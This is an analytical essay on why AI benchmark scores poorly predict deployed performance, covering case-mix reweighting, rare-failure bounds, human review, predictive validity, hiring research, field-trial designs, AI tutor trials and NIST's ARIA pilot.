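Suppose a model correctly settles 95% of an insurer's routine claims and 40% of its irregular ones. It would score 95% on a test suite with only routine claims. In an office where 20% of claims are irregular, it would settle 84% correctly (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40), and where 40% are irregular it would settle 73% correctly, even though it is equally good at each type of claim in all three settings.

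The insurer can correct this error by reweighting the test's success rates by the share of each kind of claim in its own records. This works only if the suite contains enough irregular claims. If there are ten and the model gets four right, the 40% success rate has a standard error of about 15 points (√(0.4 × 0.6 / 10) ≈ 0.15), which adds about 6 points of uncertainty to the overall rate in the office where 40% of claims are irregular. Reweighting also requires the test's builders to publish results for each kind of case. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) describes 60 customer-support tasks, of which 30% are routine, 40% complex and 30% edge cases that need a human. It gives success rates only for customer support as a whole, so a call centre where 80% of enquiries are routine can't reweight them.

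Reweighting also can't correct for a change in success within each kind of case. In the office with 20% irregular claims, vague requests might lower success on routine claims to 90%, and missing documents might lower it to 25% on irregular ones. The real rate would then be 77% instead of 84%. With a prime marking the office's values, the whole difference from the test is

P′ − P = Σₖ (w′ₖ − wₖ) × pₖ + Σₖ w′ₖ × (p′ₖ − pₖ)

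The change in case mix accounts for 11 of the 18 points, and the change within each kind of case accounts for the other 7. The insurer can calculate the 11 points from old claims files before it buys anything. It has to run the model on its own claims, under its own conditions, to find the other 7.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Some failures matter even if they are rare, such as paying a claim to the wrong person. A model that never does this in 200 tests may still do it occasionally. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 200 tests is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 1.49%. The tests give a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate. At that rate, an office that handles 10,000 claims a month would make about 150 wrong payments a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

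The calculation assumes that the 200 tests are independent. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI framework for deciding whether an agent is fit for a particular job, doesn't count repeated runs of the same case as new cases. Running 20 claims ten times each produces 200 results, but if the model always treats a given claim the same way, they are equivalent to only 20 independent tests and the bound rises to 14%. Claims from the same customer or branch can also resemble one another, so the paper recommends calculating the uncertainty over customers or branches instead of individual claims.

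The tests must also come from the same mix of cases as the real work. If all 200 were routine, they set no limit on the failure rate for irregular claims. In the office where irregular claims make up 20% of the work, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1.5% + 20%, or about 21%.

### When a person checks some of the work

Many employers will have staff check at least part of a model's output. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that a model's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well people do with its help. Chatrath and colleagues show one reason for this. In their main example, an agent reviews a patient's records and states how confident it is in its answer. The hospital accepts answers above a certain confidence and sends the others to a clinician. The success rate of the whole arrangement is

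R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a the share of those that are correct, and h the reviewer's success rate on the rest.

Two agents that each get 80 of 100 cases right can lead to very different results when a person reviews the cases they flag as uncertain. If one agent flags 30 cases that include 15 of its 20 mistakes, 65 of the 70 answers accepted without review are correct. With a reviewer who gets 95% of the flagged cases right, the total is 93.5%. If the other agent also flags 30 cases, but its flags are unrelated to its mistakes, only 56 of the 70 accepted answers are correct, and the total with the same reviewer is 84.5%.

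Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 cases and found that two with nearly the same accuracy needed different amounts of human review. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews than Sonnet 5.

To guard against chance results, the procedure selects the confidence threshold on one set of cases and tests it on another. The agent qualifies only if the lower confidence bound for R reaches the target. But h may be an assumption, and a reviewer's usual success rate could be too high for the cases an agent is unsure about, which are probably harder than average.

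### Why predictive validity is hard to estimate

These calculations start from success rates on individual cases. A buyer who relies on published scores also needs to know whether models with higher scores do better at work, which is the question of predictive validity. The usual measure is a correlation. For each model i, researchers need a test score xᵢ and an outcome from the workplace yᵢ, such as the share of claims settled without a dispute. With x̄ and ȳ as the averages, the correlation is

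r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The correlation between test score and deployment outcome is 1 if the outcome rises in a straight line with the score, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. Even a correlation of 1 does not mean that the score correctly predicts the success rate. If every model did 20 points worse at work than in the test, the correlation would still be 1.

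Each model provides only one pair of numbers, a test score and a deployment outcome, however many tasks it attempts. Nubank had four versions of its agent to compare. With four pairs, a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction occurs 10% of the time even when scores and outcomes are unrelated.

Comparing more pairs of scores doesn't always give a clear answer. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance, and compares teams' ranks on the public leaderboard with their ranks in a hidden evaluation. For planning tasks, the rank correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams. For execution tasks, it was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45, so the leaderboard could have been moderately useful or badly misleading for execution. Even in planning, the 20 teams had only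 eight different public scores, and hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. The hidden evaluation was also a test, so these results don't show how the agents would perform in a factory.

A narrow range of scores causes a further problem. Buyers usually consider only a few leading models, whose scores are close together. If r is the correlation across all models and u is the spread of scores (their standard deviation) among the leaders divided by the spread among all models, the correlation among the leaders is about

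r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If test scores correlate with deployment performance at r = 0.7 across all models, and the standard deviation of scores among the strongest models is 0.3 times that of the full set (u = 0.3), the correlation among the strongest models, r′, is only 0.28. A test that is good at separating weak models from strong ones can therefore be little help in choosing among the strongest.

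Products also change faster than their outcomes become known. If a firm needs a year to learn how many claims end in a dispute, the supplier may have replaced the model several times by then, in which case the outcome would no longer apply to the version that was tested.

### What the CLEAR study correlated

Mehta's *Beyond Accuracy* appears to supply the missing evidence on how test scores relate to deployment. It proposes an index, CLEAR, that combines cost, latency (response time), efficacy (task success), assurance (security and policy compliance) and reliability. According to the abstract, CLEAR has a correlation of 0.83 with "production success", compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone.

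Fifteen people who lead AI deployments at companies each looked at results for 40 randomly assigned tasks and rated the six agents' readiness to deploy on a five-point scale. The 0.83 is the correlation between CLEAR scores and those ratings. It is evidence about what experienced buyers look for. The experts may well be good judges, but nobody put the agents into production, so the study has no outcomes to check their ratings against. They said they valued reliability most, followed by policy compliance and cost. CLEAR includes all three, so a fairly high correlation is to be expected.

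Mehta also doesn't state how many pairs went into the correlations. The usual significance test for a correlation over n pairs uses

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

Mehta reports a correlation of 0.41 with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong 3% of the time. The p-value would be about 0.13 with one data pair for each of the 15 experts, and about 0.42 with one for each of the six agents. A p-value of 0.03 requires about 28 pairs, which matches none of the numbers in the study's description. With the 600 individual ratings, the p-value would be far smaller than 0.03, though ratings by the same expert are not independent.

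The comparison also puts accuracy at a disadvantage, because the six agents' success rates fall in a narrow range, from 68.7% to 74.1%. Even those rates are uncertain. The overall table lists the Domain-Tuned agent at 70.3%, but its results in the six areas of work average about 73% when weighted by the number of tasks. That gap is more than half the difference between the best and worst agents' rates.

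Measuring more than accuracy is still worthwhile. The most accurate agent cost $5.12 per task, while another cost $0.31 and had a success rate only 5.4 points lower. That difference in cost matters to a buyer whatever the correlations are. But the 0.83 correlation should not count as evidence that CLEAR, or any other index, forecasts results in deployment.

### What work samples predict in hiring

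Personnel psychologists have both test scores and job performance ratings for many people, data that AI researchers lack. One of their methods, the work-sample test, has high content validity almost by design because applicants perform part of the job, much as GDPval has a model write a professional's report.

Its predictive validity is more modest. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, restate results they published in 2022, in which work samples had an average correlation of 0.33 with job performance. An influential review from 1998 had put it at 0.54. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, the better scorer of two random applicants is also the better worker with probability

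1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

which is about 61% for a correlation of 0.33 and 68% for 0.54.

Sackett and colleagues revised the figures for many hiring methods, in some cases because newer data had appeared and in others because earlier reviewers had wrongly corrected for a narrow range of scores. When an employer hires only applicants with high scores, the correlation between scores and job performance is lower among those hired than it would be among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. The earlier reviewers based the size of this adjustment on studies that had tested applicants and followed those who were hired. But they also applied it to studies of existing employees, which made up about 80% of the total. Employers had chosen these people in other ways, and their scores usually covered nearly as wide a range as applicants' scores, so the large adjustment often inflated the average.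 Sackett and colleagues leave out the correction where they have no sound basis for it, which may make some of their estimates slightly low.

AI researchers could make the same mistake. A developer who finds a weak correlation among leading models could use the formula for r′ in reverse and report a strong correlation for models in general. This is legitimate only if the developer knows how much narrower the range is in that sample.

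In the hiring data, validity also varies much between workplaces. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, have a higher average validity than work samples, at 0.42, but vary more. Sackett and colleagues estimate that in one setting in ten, validity is below 0.18 for structured interviews and below 0.21 for work samples. An employer that cannot run its own study might therefore prefer work samples, despite their lower average.

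Making a test resemble the job improves prediction less than one might expect. Sackett and colleagues conclude that job-specific methods generally predict better than measures of general traits, but tests of general mental ability have a correlation of 0.31 with job performance, almost as high as work samples. These figures don't transfer to AI, because models differ from one another in different ways than applicants do. A person who passes a work sample will also usually know to ask a colleague when a file is missing, but we can't assume that a model will. Still, decades of research on people give no reason to expect a realistic test to predict performance precisely.

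### Four ways to observe a model at work

An employer who wants outcomes from its own workplace has several designs to choose from.

| Design | How it works | What it is good for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The model handles real cases, but staff make the decisions and customers never see its output | Testing on real cases with little risk | Nobody reacts to the model, and the staff's answers may be wrong |
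| Staged rollout | A few teams get the model before the others | Finding practical faults early | Keen teams volunteer first, and other things change meanwhile |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which staff, customers or cases get the model | Measuring the model's effect on an outcome | It is slow, and the product may change before it ends |
| Incident review | Staff report failures and investigate them | Finding the causes of serious failures | Many failures go unreported |

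The obvious standard for judging a model in shadow running is what the staff decided, but staff make mistakes. If claims handlers make the right choice between paying and refusing 90% of the time, a perfect model will agree with them in only 90% of cases. A model that is right equally often but makes its mistakes independently will agree in 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). One that copies the handlers' mistakes as well as their correct decisions will agree in every case and look best. The employer can avoid this by asking senior staff to judge the disagreements, and some of the agreements, without telling them which answer came from the model. Shadow running still can't show how customers would answer the model's questions or dispute its decisions, because they never see either.

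A staged rollout includes these reactions, but users choose what to give the model. Developers in METR's study withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and office staff may not give difficult cases to a new agent. The employer should therefore record all the work that arrives, including work that nobody gives to the model. It can also choose at random which teams go first, which makes the rollout a randomised trial at little extra cost.

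Trials often have to randomise whole teams, because colleagues share advice and a person without the tool may learn from one who has it. This reduces the amount of information. If m people work in each team and their results have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample is smaller than the head count by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same team, the design effect is 1.9, so 200 employees provide about as much information as 105 independent ones.

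Incident reports count only the failures that staff notice and report. If staff notice half of a model's mistakes and report 40% of those they notice, ten reports stand for 50 mistakes. If a new version makes just as many mistakes but words them so well that staff notice only a quarter, the same reporting rate produces five reports, and the model appears to have improved. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of incident reporting and monitoring as one reason it is hard to tell how well current safety practices work.

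*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that a widely used model from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases, although it had done well in internal validation. A hospital cannot find these misses in its log of warnings, because the system gave no warning for those patients. Somebody has to check a random sample of the patients who triggered no warning. The paper discusses 28 deployments in all and argues that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against what happens in use. Mondal and Bhardwaj picked the cases to illustrate that argument, so the collection does not show how often a good test result precedes a failure.

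### Three trials of AI tutors

Even a well-run trial gives a result for one place and one way of using the product. Schools and universities have run several large trials of AI tutors, and the results differ considerably.

Google tested the Guided Learning feature of its Gemini model with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports that eight weeks of use raised mathematics scores by 0.258 standard deviations compared with the control group, more than a year of typical progress there. Teachers planned the lessons, and Google asked them to use the tool in half of their weekly lessons, according to the technical report, *Teaching with Gemini*. As a result, 69% of pupils reached the usage target. Ghahramani puts the usual figure for voluntary educational software at 5%. Pupils who were already good at mathematics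 gained most. Google, which makes the product, ran the trial with partners.

The gains were much smaller in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee schools. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly assigned whole grades to use the learning site Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without the tutor. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

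The Tennessee trial measured the combined effect of Khan Academy and its tutor, Khanmigo, against a control group that often used other learning software. It can't show how much the tutor alone contributed, because it had no third group using Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The tutor also changed during the trial. Pupils had to click to open it for more than a year, until Khan Academy made it open automatically on 29 January 2026.

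*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a third trial, in which lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses. It covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Learning improved, but engagement and satisfaction with the course did not change. A university that relied on its usual student surveys would have concluded that the tools made no difference. Because the lecturers built many different tools, the average result doesn't show which tools another university should copy.

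These trials differ in country, age group, product, length and what the control group did, so location alone may not explain the different results. Use can also vary widely even for a single product. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which pupils used one AI tutoring programme for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the programme called for two 30-minute sessions. A test of how well the model explains fractions would give the same score in both districts.

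A field trial's result also depends on which outcome it measures. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which secondary-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it. The tool would have looked beneficial in a trial that counted only solved problems. An office could make the same mistake if it measured how fast trainees finish their work with AI but not what they can do without it.

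*StudentBench* (2026) also produces the kind of data that predictive validity requires. It randomly assigns students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and measures how much they improve on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Students with an AI tutor aren't told which model they have, and the study adds new models as they become available. Researchers can therefore compare the learning gain from each model with that model's benchmark scores. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains overall. But the students had tutoring sessions as part of a study, while most pupils in Tennessee had to decide for themselves whether to ask for help and usually didn't.

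### Combining model tests, red teaming and field tests

NIST's ARIA programme compares different kinds of evidence about the same application. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to plan meals, plan a trip, or discuss a television series without giving away the plot. Each went through three kinds of test. In model testing, it was given a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it to get information they might want. NIST designed the field tests to show what people encounter in regular use, and whether, how often and for whom this has good or bad effects.

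The example results in NIST (2025) are risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means the application was less valid and reliable.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, but each row shows how much an application's result depends on the kind of test. The fixed prompts made the trip planner and the television guide look less risky than they did in the field, and made the meal planner look much riskier. The field scores include users' own opinions and the fixed-prompt scores don't, which could explain part of the difference, but the pattern is the same when only the judgements of NIST's trained annotators are used.

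The prompts are a more likely explanation. The meal planner had only eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. They included requests on behalf of a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease, and one for food that was "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users would rarely ask for such awkward combinations. The television guide had three prompts, so one bad answer could change its score a lot.

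The annotators also could not always tell whether an application had broken its rules. They answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgements, although they could read the whole conversation. An employer who reviews a model's work from logs should expect a similar share of unclear cases and decide in advance how to count them.

ARIA's field tests are closer to ordinary use than a list of prompts, but NIST told participants to suppose they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, and afterwards asked how likely they were to cook the recommended dish. A study of real deployment would have to recruit people who were going to cook dinner anyway, then find out what they made and whether it contained anything they could not eat.
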